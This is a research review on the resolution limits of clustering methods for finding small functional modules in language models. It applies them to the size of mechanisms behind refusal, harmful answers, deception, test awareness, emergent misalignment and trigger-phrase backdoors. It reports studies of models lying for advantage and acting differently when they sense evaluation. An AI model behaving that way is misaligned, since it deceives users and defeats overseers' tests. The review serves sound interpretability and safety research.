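# Resolution limits in finding small functional modules inside large models

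## What a functional module is and how clustering can miss one

A functional module in a neural network is a set of the network's parts that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as adding two numbers or making a verb agree with its subject. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, would like to catalogue the modules in a large language model without naming every computation in advance. One approach, borrowed from network science, is to represent the model as a graph, a set of points with links between them, and run a clustering algorithm that divides the points into groups. Each group is a candidate module that researchers can then test on the model itself.

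Clustering algorithms can merge small groups into larger ones, no matter how distinct the small groups are, and some groups show up so weakly in the graph that no known efficient algorithm can recover them. These limits matter most when someone looks for a small mechanism with large consequences, such as one that changes a model's behaviour when a secret phrase appears, and finds nothing. How strongly that result suggests the mechanism is absent depends on the ways the search could have failed.

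### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. At each token position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the stream as a shared communication channel that every part of the model reads from and adds its results to. Because these results add up, a part near the start of the model can influence any later part, even one many steps away.

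The model is a sequence of layers, each with two blocks. In the attention block, several attention heads move information between token positions. Each head compares a "query" computed at one position with "keys" computed at that position and the earlier ones. The match determines how much the head takes from each position, and a separate set of "values" determines what it carries over. The second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the neuron as then adding that number times one fixed vector back to the stream. The size and sign of what a neuron adds can therefore vary, but it always lies along the same line.

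The models that Li and Subramani studied, of roughly two to four billion parameters, have between 234 and 1,188 parts at the level of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 at the level of neurons.

A circuit is a sparse subgraph of the model's computation responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers usually choose a behaviour first, then trace its circuit using prompts that elicit it. A clustering search doesn't start from a chosen behaviour, which makes it appealing but also causes most of its problems.

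### Graphs, communities and modularity

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. A link may have a weight, a number that measures the strength of the connection. The degree of a node is the number of its links or, in a weighted graph, the sum of their weights. A community is a group of nodes connected more strongly to each other than to the rest of the graph. A partition assigns each node to exactly one group.

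To choose among partitions, an algorithm needs a score. The most common one is modularity, which Newman and Girvan introduced and which Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write as

Q = Σ_s [ l_s/L − (d_s/2L)² ]

The sum runs over the groups s of the partition. L is the number of links in the graph, l_s is the number of links with both ends in group s, and d_s is the sum of the degrees of the nodes in s. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The second is the share expected if links were placed at random while every node kept its degree. The L links have 2L ends, and d_s of those ends belong to group s, so the chance that a random link has both ends in s is (d_s/2L)². For weighted links, sums of weights replace the counts.

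Suppose a network has six nodes, A to F. A, B and C form one triangle, D, E and F form another, and a link joins C to D. The network has L = 7 links, so 2L = 14. Nodes C and D have degree 3 and the others have degree 2, so each triangle has a total degree of 7.

| Partition | Calculation | Q |
|---|---|---|
| The two triangles | 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] | 0.357 |
| A and B against the other four | [1/7 − (4/14)²] + [4/7 − (10/14)²] | 0.122 |
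| All six nodes in one group | 7/7 − (14/14)² | 0 |
| Six groups of one node | 0 − (4 × 2² + 2 × 3²)/14² | −0.173 |

The two triangles correctly score highest. Nobody can fill in the whole table for a large graph, because the number of partitions grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Algorithms instead find a good partition that may not be the best. A value of Q also means little by itself, because random graphs can reach high values through chance fluctuations. Fortunato and Barthélemy therefore say each value should be compared with that of a random graph of the same size.

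Some work on neural networks uses the normalised cut instead. This measure divides the weight of the links leaving each group by the total degree of the group's nodes, then adds up the results. A low total means the groups are well separated. The two triangles score 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29, and splitting off A and B scores 0.7. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, applied this measure to the weights of trained image classifiers, always using twelve groups. Occasionally the total was near zero because small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. They reasonably retrained those networks, since they could learn little from such a value about the bulk of the network, but someone looking for small modules would have wanted to examine those groups.

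### Why a community need not be a module

A functional module is a set of neurons defined by what it computes. Finding out what it computes requires intervening on the model, usually by ablation, which means switching off part of the model to see how its output changes. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in six different layers of the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after the article "an". Given the text "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but it changes to "crucial" when the six neurons are switched off.

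A community, by contrast, is defined by its links. Densely linked nodes often do a job together, but this isn't guaranteed. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman tested whether dense links lead to a shared function by building the links first and then looking for the function. They trained networks made of two dense halves of 100 neurons each, and controlled what fraction of the possible connections between the halves was present. Each half received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the digits had the same parity (both odd or both even). The halves needed to exchange only one bit, so each could have specialised in its own digit.

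In Béna and Goodman's networks, which have two equal halves and so a maximum modularity of 0.5, the halves showed little or no specialisation at 0.35, with about 18% of the cross-connections in place. Two of the three measures of specialisation began to rise only above 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the cross-connections remained. A later version with smaller halves, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), again found only weak specialisation above 0.4. Fortunato and Barthélemy mention 0.3 to 0.4 as the level above which a partition usually reflects real modules. That may hold for modules defined by dense links, but in Béna and Goodman's networks a score above that level is very weak evidence of a division of labour. Links and function could be more closely related in a large model than in these toy networks, but a high score alone does not show that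 the groups are functional modules.

Network scientists have found the same gap in social and biological data. Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014), in *Community detection in networks*, compared the output of standard algorithms with known labels of the nodes and found that in many large networks the algorithms failed to recover the labelled groups. This is not necessarily the algorithm's fault, as Zachary's karate club shows. The graph records friendships among 34 club members who later split into two factions, and researchers commonly treat the factions as the right answer. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, scored many two-group partitions of this graph under a stochastic block model, a random graph in which the chance of a link depends only on the groups of its two nodes. Two quite different partitions stood out.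 One was close to the factions, and the other, which scored higher, separated leaders from followers. Both are real features of the club, but an algorithm that returns only the best partition will report just one of them.

Partitioning can also miss a module because it assigns each neuron to only one group, even if the neuron takes part in several computations. Li and Subramani traced circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, from addition to science questions, and found 17 attention heads and MLP blocks that belonged to all six. If a partition gave each task its own group, each of these shared components could be in only one group, so at least five of the six circuits would be incomplete.

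### Four ways to miss a module

Peel and colleagues list four reasons why a search may fail to return an expected grouping: the labels are unrelated to the links; the labels and the communities reflect different aspects of the graph; the graph has no communities, or none that anyone could detect; or the algorithm performed poorly. They observe that most work in the field assumes the algorithm performed poorly. The list needs some rearranging for a search inside a neural network, mainly because the researcher also chooses how to make the graph.

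Even when the graph contains the module as a clear community, clustering may merge it with others. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed that the partition with the highest modularity can combine fully connected groups, even when only a single link joins one group to the next. Collecting more prompts does not fix this. Researchers can instead change the clustering step by using a score with an adjustable resolution or, as Fortunato and Barthélemy suggest, by looking for smaller groups inside each group the algorithm returned. Both take little compute because they use the saved graph and do not require running the model again.

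Changing the score doesn't help when the signal is weak, but more observations may. If the members of a module link to each other only slightly more than to outsiders, chance variation in a sparse graph hides the difference, and below a certain strength no known efficient algorithm does better than guessing. In a graph that counts how often two neurons matter for the same prediction, using more prompts can make it clear whether the members are more strongly linked. More observations can't improve a graph of the model's weights, because the weights are already complete, so the researcher has to find another kind of link.

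Some modules never appear in the graph. Shilov and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on about ten million prompts, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. They linked two neurons only if both ranked among the five most influential in their layers on at least five of the same prompts, and did so far more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They measured influence only at the last token. These choices are sensible for a graph of this size, but they exclude attention heads and any influence a neuron has at earlier tokens. They also miss any module that is active only on a phrase absent from the prompts, however strong its effect.

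The modules that clustering finds depend on how the links between neurons are defined. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) grouped the neurons of small image classifiers in two ways, by how they respond to inputs and by how they affect outputs. Different measures of response mostly produced similar groups, and so did different measures of effect. But the groups based on response had little in common with those based on effect, so a module that stands out in one kind of graph may not show up in the other.

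The choice of nodes can also hide a module. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for double dissociation, a neuroscience test in which damage to one part impairs only one function and damage to another part impairs only the other. They took recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks and tried to separate two tasks that have no computation in common. In one type of network, ablating sets of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00, and optimising the assignment of neurons to tasks raised it only to 0.08. When they first rotated the space of activations, so that each part was a combination of many neurons, the score rose to 0.37, and a more flexible transformation raised it to 0.47. The two functions were separable, but they used the same neurons in different proportions. The evidence for language models is less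 direct. Saha and colleagues checked whether one part of the space retrieves sentences with the same grammar and another part retrieves sentences with the same meaning. If large models often work this way, no clustering of single neurons will find these modules, and the remedy is to build the graph from different prompts, links or nodes.

The last possibility is that the behaviour has no compact module. Li and Subramani took the most influential tenth of a model's neurons on each example of a task and asked how many recurred in at least half of the examples. The median was around 4%. Ablating these recurring neurons still hurt their own task far more than ablating other tasks' neurons did, so a small common core exists, but most of the neurons the model uses change from one example to the next. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report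 something similar for facts. They find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts and can be interpreted individually. When a behaviour is this spread out, better clustering won't find a compact module, and researchers do better to study the behaviour directly or stop requiring its mechanism to be small.

These failures are hard to tell apart from the list of groups, because in each case the list lacks the one that mattered. Using communities of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of held-out prompts. For the other prompts, they suggest that some of the computations may not depend on a few neurons, and that the method may have missed some that do.

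## How small the mechanisms behind safety-relevant behaviour are

Mechanisms that matter for safety may or may not fit into the 128 neurons that Shilov and colleagues allowed. Researchers have measured several such mechanisms, mostly in open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and report sets ranging from eight attention heads to 20,000 neurons. Many of these counts are cut-offs that the researchers chose in advance. Changing a set of that size is enough to change the behaviour, but a smaller set might do the same.

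### Recognising and answering harmful requests

Early work looked for the neurons that safety training changes. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three models before and after safety training and ranked neurons by how much their activations differed. They then ran the earlier version of each model with the top-ranked neurons' activations copied from the safety-trained version. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons gave the earlier version over 90% of the trained version's safety performance, while copying those of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The 20,000 are 5.7% of the neurons in Llama2-7b, 4.4% in Mistral-7b and 2.9% in Gemma-7b. Many of them also ranked highly when Chen and colleagues used the same method for helpfulness. A partition cannot represent this overlap because it assigns each neuron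 to only one module.

More recent counts are lower, partly because they measure something narrower. In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond specifically to harmful requests. They compared activations on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, dropped neurons that also responded strongly to ordinary exam questions, and ranked the rest by how reliably each one separated the two sets. Holding the top neurons at their average activation on harmful prompts made the models refuse. When a detector applied this only to suspicious requests in Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate of four jailbreak attacks (prompts designed to get around safety training) fell from 24.1% to 5.6% with 1,000 neurons and to 2.0% with 2,500.

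Zhao and colleagues describe their 2,500 selected neurons as roughly 0.2% of the model, but they count each neuron's two input vectors separately. By the usual definition, they selected between 1,250 and 2,500 neurons, or 0.24% to 0.47% of the total. They also report that harmful and harmless prompts produce statistically different activations in almost every neuron, which is why they selected a fixed number of neurons instead of using a threshold. A few thousand neurons can trigger a refusal, but the information that a request is harmful reaches nearly the whole model.

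The smallest share comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), in which Orgad, Wei and colleagues looked for the individual weights a model needs to write a harmful answer. They scored each weight W by W × ∂L/∂W, where L measures how improbable a given harmful answer is under the model. The score estimates how L would change if the weight were set to zero. They then zeroed the weights that most supported harmful answers, sparing any that ordinary tasks relied on. Zeroing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks. Depending on the model's size, that is between about 40,000 and 320,000 weights.

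Two controls strengthen this result. Removing the next-ranked weights, or random weights of similar magnitude, did not have the same effect. The method also could not isolate factual knowledge in the same way, so it doesn't find a small separable set of weights for every ability. Removing weights chosen using one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced others, such as hate speech. Orgad and colleagues claim only that these weights are necessary. A model left with only these weights does not work at all.

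### Deception and awareness of being tested

For deception, the best measurements are of attention heads. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, put four reasoning models in five situations where lying would benefit the model but nobody asks it to lie, including a bluffing card game and a used-car sale. They sampled 50 continuations from various points in the model's written reasoning to find the sentence at which a deceptive outcome became much more likely. They then replaced the activations of selected heads during that sentence with activations from an honest alternative, and looked for the smallest set of heads that at least halved the sentence's probability in the card game.

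The selected heads numbered 8 in R1-Distill Llama-8B (0.8% of all heads), 32 in R1-Distill Qwen-7B (4.1%), 64 in R1-Distill Qwen-14B (3.3%) and 128 in GPT-OSS-20B (8.3%). All four counts are powers of two, so they probably come from doubling the number of heads at each step and are not exact sizes. In the other four situations, the same heads lowered the probability of deceptive sentences by 31% to 77%, while random heads typically lowered it by less than 15%. The effect on behaviour was weaker. When Merrill and Srivastava steered the selected heads in R1-Distill Qwen-7B for 50 tokens, the deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. The model could still become deceptive later in its reasoning, so this result probably understates the heads' importance, but other parts of the model may also contribute. Lying on instruction may need even fewer heads. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found that only a handful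 of the 64 heads in two layers mattered much.

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than it would in use. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied remarks in a model's reasoning such as "This appears to be a test." In QwQ-32B, they compared each neuron's activation in 147 such sentences with its activation in the rest of the same reasoning, and ranked all 1,769,472 neurons by the difference. They then fixed the top neurons at their average level outside those sentences. In the main experiments, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses contained such remarks before the intervention, depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing 5,000 neurons, 0.28% of the total, reduced this to at most 1.4%. On another benchmark, fixing 1,000 neurons reduced QwQ-32B's rate from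 18.7% to 2.7%.

These neurons are few, but the top 1,000 are spread throughout the model's 64 layers, with at most 47 in any one layer. Feng and colleagues found that the same neurons also contribute to refusal. Of 20 high-ranking neurons they examined individually, nine clearly promoted words related to testing, and about five had no recognisable theme.

Evaluation awareness is harder to measure when the model never puts it into words. Researchers usually look for it with a linear probe, which reads a single direction in the model's activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) fitted a direction at each of a model's 80 layers and kept the best one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the signal peaked in the middle or later layers of five models, but in a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the same readout worked only in the first few layers. The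 best probe in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) had a median AUC of only 0.661 across four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the probes are this unreliable, any estimate of the size of the mechanism behind unspoken awareness would be a guess.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad example, such as wrong medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and some trace it to very few features. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. The feature that best steered the original model towards misalignment responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution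 of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found several such features in four open-weight models, including ones related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal.

Orgad and colleagues found a small set of weights here too. Before fine-tuning, they removed weights chosen from the top 0.001% to 0.01%, again sparing those needed for ordinary tasks. The models still learned to give the bad advice but misbehaved less on other subjects. In most cases, removing weights chosen for one type of bad advice also helped with another.

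The method of fine-tuning may affect how compact the change is. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the change in each weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices, whereas full fine-tuning can change every weight freely. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared the two methods in Qwen2.5-32B, using examples of insecure code. The LoRA changes lined up with an existing "misaligned persona" direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, but the changes from full fine-tuning were diffuse. Evidence of compactness from LoRA experiments is therefore a poor guide to fully fine-tuned models.

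Some of the measured change may not be misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length explained most of why a few good examples seemed to undo the misbehaviour almost at once. The same problem affects a direction computed from good and bad answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) averages the difference over 50 pairs of answers and warns that the result may also reflect their content or style.

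### The case for spread-out mechanisms

Refusal is the most studied of these behaviours, and explanations of it have grown more complicated. According to *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in activation space controls refusal, and work in 2025 separated the direction for refusing from one for recognising harm. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified several directions that affect refusal independently, although each additional one had less effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but all shared a core of dictionary entries, with additional entries specific to each kind.

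Many parts of the model contribute to these directions. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the top attention head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' specific contribution to refusal. The top ten accounted for 45%, and reaching 80% took 67 heads. MLP blocks supplied 38% of the total signal. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with a few large contributions from attention and many small ones from MLP blocks across the layers.

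Redundancy is a bigger problem for finding a single refusal module. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two methods to select the most important 1% of a model for refusal. The two selections shared only 3% to 6% of their combined members, compared with 0.5% for random selections. Yet in four models, editing either selection was enough to make the model refuse. Finding one such set provides a way to control refusal, but other sets that share few members with it would also work.

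Studies also disagree about where the mechanism is in the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm-recognising neurons of Zhao and colleagues are most common in layers 12 to 16. Orgad and colleagues found that refusal depends on five to seven consecutive layers around the middle or upper half of each model they tested. But *C-ΔΘ* (2026) places refusal in the early and late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, largely skipping the middle. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found the strongest heads late in its Llama and Qwen models but spread over a wide range of layers in Gemma. The methods may be detecting different stages of one process, since recognising harm, deciding to refuse and wording the refusal need not happen in the same place. *C-ΔΘ* selects 25,395 of 126,976 MLP output channels, but this count is weak evidence of the mechanism's size because the method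 always keeps the top 20%.

The ability to write harmful answers is spread more widely. Orgad and colleagues had to remove their selected weights from half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers to match the full effect, and half was not enough in the two Qwen models. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) instead describes a few final-layer neurons that act as a gate. Both accounts can be true if the gate depends on signals from many earlier layers.

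Other evidence also counts against a separate region for safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions in which helpful and harmful fine-tuning change the weights. The two sets overlapped heavily, and the study found no set of directions reserved for safety. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that the directions for emergent misalignment varied with the subject of the training data, although earlier work had reported similar ones.

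Most of this evidence can be reconciled if a small part of the model controls a behaviour and a much larger part produces it. Changing a few thousand neurons, or a tiny fraction of the weights, can switch the behaviour on or off. A clustering search might find the small controlling part, but only if its neurons or weights are also strongly linked to each other.

### Why one direction can involve thousands of neurons

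A direction and a set of neurons are different units, and a mechanism can be small in one and large in the other. If a_j is the activation of neuron j and w_j its fixed output vector, then along a direction d of length one an MLP block adds

Σ_j a_j (w_j · d)

*SWEET* (2026) uses this kind of projection to score how much each neuron or attention head contributes to a direction. A total of 10 could come from one neuron contributing 10 or from 1,000 neurons contributing 0.01 each. Later layers that read only this direction receive the same signal either way. A probe would return one direction in both cases, but a search that clusters neurons would have to recover a group of 1,000 in the second.

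Nearly every neuron also adds a little to nearly every direction in the residual stream, because two random directions are almost never exactly orthogonal. The residual stream of QwQ-32B has 5,120 dimensions, so the dot product of two random unit vectors in it typically has a magnitude of around 1/√5120, or 0.014. Feng and colleagues encountered this problem when they used a probe to measure unspoken awareness of testing. Fixing the 30,000 top-ranked neurons lowered the probe's score on prompts by 1.98, but fixing 30,000 random ones lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the apparent effect could therefore have come from disturbing so many neurons, regardless of which ones they were.

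One way to connect neurons and directions is to measure how much of a direction a given set of neurons could produce. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) does this for Arabic dialects by projecting the dialect's direction onto the space spanned by the selected neurons' output vectors. A low value means the neurons cannot account for the direction, but a high value is informative only for small sets, since any 5,120 linearly independent vectors in QwQ-32B can produce every direction.

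The rank of a fine-tuning change is similarly misleading, because a low-rank change can still affect many neurons and weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) explains that a rank-r change to an m × n matrix has r(m + n − r) degrees of freedom but is usually dense. For example, a rank-one change to a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix has 10,239 degrees of freedom but can alter all 26 million weights.

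The number of weights also doesn't determine the number of neurons involved. A neuron in Qwen2.5-32B has 15,360 weights. The 160,000 to 320,000 weights that Orgad and colleagues set to zero in a model of this size would fill only 10 to 20 neurons if packed together, but they could also be spread one per neuron across more than 100,000 neurons.

The sets in these studies would contain roughly 1,000 to 20,000 nodes in a graph whose nodes are neurons. Chen, Zhao, Feng and their colleagues all ranked neurons one at a time, which doesn't show whether the high-ranking ones work together. A set of 5,000 could be one module, hundreds of modules as small as the six-neuron grammar group or the 28 neurons tied to addition, or neurons from larger modules that mostly do something else. A search for safety-relevant mechanisms should therefore be able to resolve groups from a handful of neurons up to several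 thousand.

| Behaviour | Model | Size | Share of that unit | Measurement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of safety training | Llama2-7b | 20,000 neurons | 5.7% | Copying activations restored over 90% of safety performance | Chen and colleagues |
| Recognising harmful requests | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,250–2,500 neurons | 0.24–0.47% | Holding activations at "harmful" levels triggered refusal | Zhao and colleagues |
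| Writing harmful answers | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and 32B | About 40,000–320,000 weights | 0.0005–0.001% | Zeroing weights reduced harmful answers | Orgad and colleagues |
| Deception | R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 attention heads | 0.8% | Swapping in honest activations made deceptive sentences less likely | Merrill and Srivastava |
| Deception | GPT-OSS-20B | 128 attention heads | 8.3% | Same method | Merrill and Srivastava |
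| Remarks about being tested | QwQ-32B | 5,000 neurons | 0.28% | Fixing activations nearly eliminated the remarks | Feng and colleagues |
| Emergent misalignment | Llama-3.1-8B | At most about 800,000 weights | At most 0.01% | Zeroing weights before fine-tuning reduced misbehaviour | Orgad and colleagues |
| Emergent misalignment | Four open-weight models | One dictionary entry | One direction | Steering raised or lowered misalignment | Vetter and colleagues |

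## Turning a model into a graph

Whether a search can find a group of ten or a thousand neurons depends first on how the researcher defines the graph's nodes and the links between them.

### Choosing the nodes

The nodes can be neurons, attention heads, whole weight matrices or features from a learned dictionary. Neurons give the finest detail available without further training, but Qwen2.5-7B has 530,432 MLP neurons (28 layers of 18,944), which makes about 141 billion pairs. Storing one four-byte number per pair would take around 560 gigabytes. Researchers therefore discard most of the links or avoid computing them, and may lose the links of a small module as a result. A graph of attention heads is far easier to handle, since a model with 1,000 heads has only half a million pairs, but it leaves out everything the MLP blocks do.

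Weight matrices are coarser still. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used them as the nodes of a graph of Llama 2. They pruned the model separately for each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and recorded what fraction of each matrix survived. ChatGPT listed the skills needed for up to 100 questions from each dataset. Combining the two gave a number B_ik for how much matrix k matters to skill i, and the link between matrices k and l was

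P_kl = Σ_i B_ik B_il

so two matrices have a strong link if they matter for the same skills. Bhandari and colleagues then ran the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups to raise modularity.

The resulting communities had different mixes of skills. But when Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned only the matrices in the community associated with certain skills, accuracy was not clearly better than with a random set of the same size. Fine-tuning every matrix worked best. These results are fair evidence against skills being confined to a few matrices, but almost no evidence about small modules, because a single MLP matrix in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 holds weights for 11,008 neurons.

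Even at the finest scale, the choice of node can greatly change a mechanism's apparent size. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the circuit for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B in two ways, using either the neuron activations inside each MLP block or the coordinates of the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. Earlier work had often used those output coordinates when comparing "neurons" with dictionary features. The circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suspect that this is because the block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, whereas nothing in the architecture ties a computation to one output coordinate.

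After a further switch to a better method of estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form when all other MLP neurons were fixed at their average activations, and lost nearly all of it when only those 200 were fixed. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Clustering the output coordinates instead would have meant looking for a diffuse mechanism of many thousands of parts.

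### Links from weights

The main advantage of building a graph from weights is that it doesn't require guessing the right prompts. If a model has a backdoor, it is in the weights even if nobody knows the phrase that triggers it.

Ordinary community detection doesn't suit weights well, though, because it looks for nodes that link to each other, and neurons in the same layer have no direct links. Two such neurons look unconnected even if they do the same job. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, instead grouped neurons with similar connections. They kept only weights above a chosen size, then fitted a statistical model in which all members of a community have the same probabilities of connecting to each neuron in the layers before and after. They assigned each neuron to the community that best explained its links.

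Watanabe and colleagues did this one layer at a time, so their communities cannot span layers. The six neurons behind "an" in Llama-3.1-8B are in six different layers, so they could at best belong to six separate communities. Thresholding also removes the sign and exact size of every weight, along with any module held together by many weak connections.

Filan and colleagues allowed groups to span layers. They linked neurons in adjacent layers, set the strength of each link to the absolute value of the weight, and grouped the neurons with spectral clustering, which approximately minimises the normalised cut. They then compared each network with 50 or 100 shuffled versions, made by shuffling the weights within each layer and clustered in the same way. Networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) were often more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffled versions.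 Large image classifiers were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100.

One experiment by Filan and colleagues suggests that this structure is related to function. They trained some networks to add the class numbers of two unrelated images, so that different neurons could usefully work on each image. They trained others to name the class shared by two images. Relative to their shuffled versions, the networks trained on unrelated images were more clusterable than those trained on images of the same class.

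The comparison is a sound test of whether the network as a whole has more structure than its weights would produce by chance, but it is a poor test for small modules. The networks trained on digits had about 1,800 nodes including inputs and outputs, or 150 per group, and the normalised cut penalises a much smaller group unless it is almost disconnected from the rest. For example, a module might have five neurons in each of two adjacent middle layers, where every layer has 256 neurons. Each member would have 512 links, only five of them to other members. If all weights were equal, 99% of the module's link weight would leave it. For half to stay inside, the internal links would have to be about 100 times as strong as the others. Pruning 90% of the weights, as Filan and colleagues did in many runs, would lower this to about nine times, provided the module's own links survived.

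Casper, Hod, Filan and colleagues added two tests of what such groups do. A group is important if ablating it harms the network more than ablating a random group of the same size, and coherent if its neurons consistently respond to related features of the input. In image classifiers, clustering the weights alone could produce groups that passed. These are good tests, but researchers can apply them only after finding a candidate module.

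Larger groups in trained networks are far from separate. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) measured clusterability as the sum of squared weights inside clusters divided by the sum of all squared weights. A random division into k equal clusters scores 1/k. When they divided a layer of an image classifier into two clusters, it scored only 0.6, against 0.5 by chance. They report similar results for the small language model Pythia-70m and call the clusters "highly enmeshed".

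A layer can be enmeshed overall and still contain a very distinct small group. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix might have equal weights everywhere except in a 10 by 10 block, where they are ten times larger. Each squared weight in the block is 100 times larger than one outside it, yet the block makes up only about 1% of the total squared weight. Placing the whole block inside one of two clusters raises the score only from 0.5 to 0.505. The figure of 0.6 is a reason to doubt that a model splits into a few independent pieces, but it has little bearing on whether the model contains a ten-neuron backdoor.

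Golechha and colleagues also trained models to have separate clusters, by rewarding clusterability alongside accuracy. In an image classifier, single clusters were sometimes both necessary and sufficient for recognising a class, but this was also true without the extra reward. In the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, one cluster usually could not make a correct prediction by itself, and the clusters of a Gemma model fine-tuned on chemistry hardly specialised by type of problem. As in Béna and Goodman's experiments, separating the connections did not reliably make the clusters specialise in different tasks.

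Large language models pose a further problem because no weight connects a neuron to a neuron in a later layer. Neurons affect later ones through the residual stream. The nearest substitute for a weight is the dot product of one neuron's output vector with the other's input vector, but this gives nearly every pair a weak link and ignores attention, which can carry a neuron's output to another token. Golechha and colleagues avoided the issue by clustering each weight matrix separately. Some of the nodes are then coordinates of the residual stream, a kind of unit that Arora and colleagues found much less compact than neurons.

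### Links from activity and influence

Correlated activations can link neurons across any number of layers, because two neurons can be active on the same inputs wherever they are in the model. However, these correlations depend on the prompts, and a neuron can be active without affecting the output. The co-attribution graph of Shilov and colleagues addresses the second problem by linking neurons that affect the same predictions. With this kind of link, the researcher has to choose which output to measure, and a module that affects something else will look inactive.

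A single neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct illustrates why the two approaches can produce different groups, as Lange and colleagues found in image classifiers. Shone and Dunlap found that this neuron promotes "John" in the model's prediction both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron would connect computer security to scripture in a graph that links neurons by what activates them, but a graph based on their effects would place it with other neurons that promote the name. Both graphs are correct, but the choice between them could change the results of a search for hacking-related modules.

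Rare behaviour is a problem for both kinds of link. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 ordinary prompts out of a million and also on the five that contain a trigger phrase. A second neuron is active only on those five. The correlation between them is about 0.07, even though both are active every time the trigger appears. The first neuron's correlation with others that are active on the same ordinary prompts could be close to 1, so the clustering will almost certainly group it with them.

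### Asking for a fixed number of modules

Many methods also require the researcher to choose the number of groups in advance. Filan and colleagues mostly used 12, and Golechha and colleagues used four for most of their work, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced ULCMOD in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*. It divides all the MLP neurons of a Qwen2.5 model into 5, 10, 15 or 20 modules.

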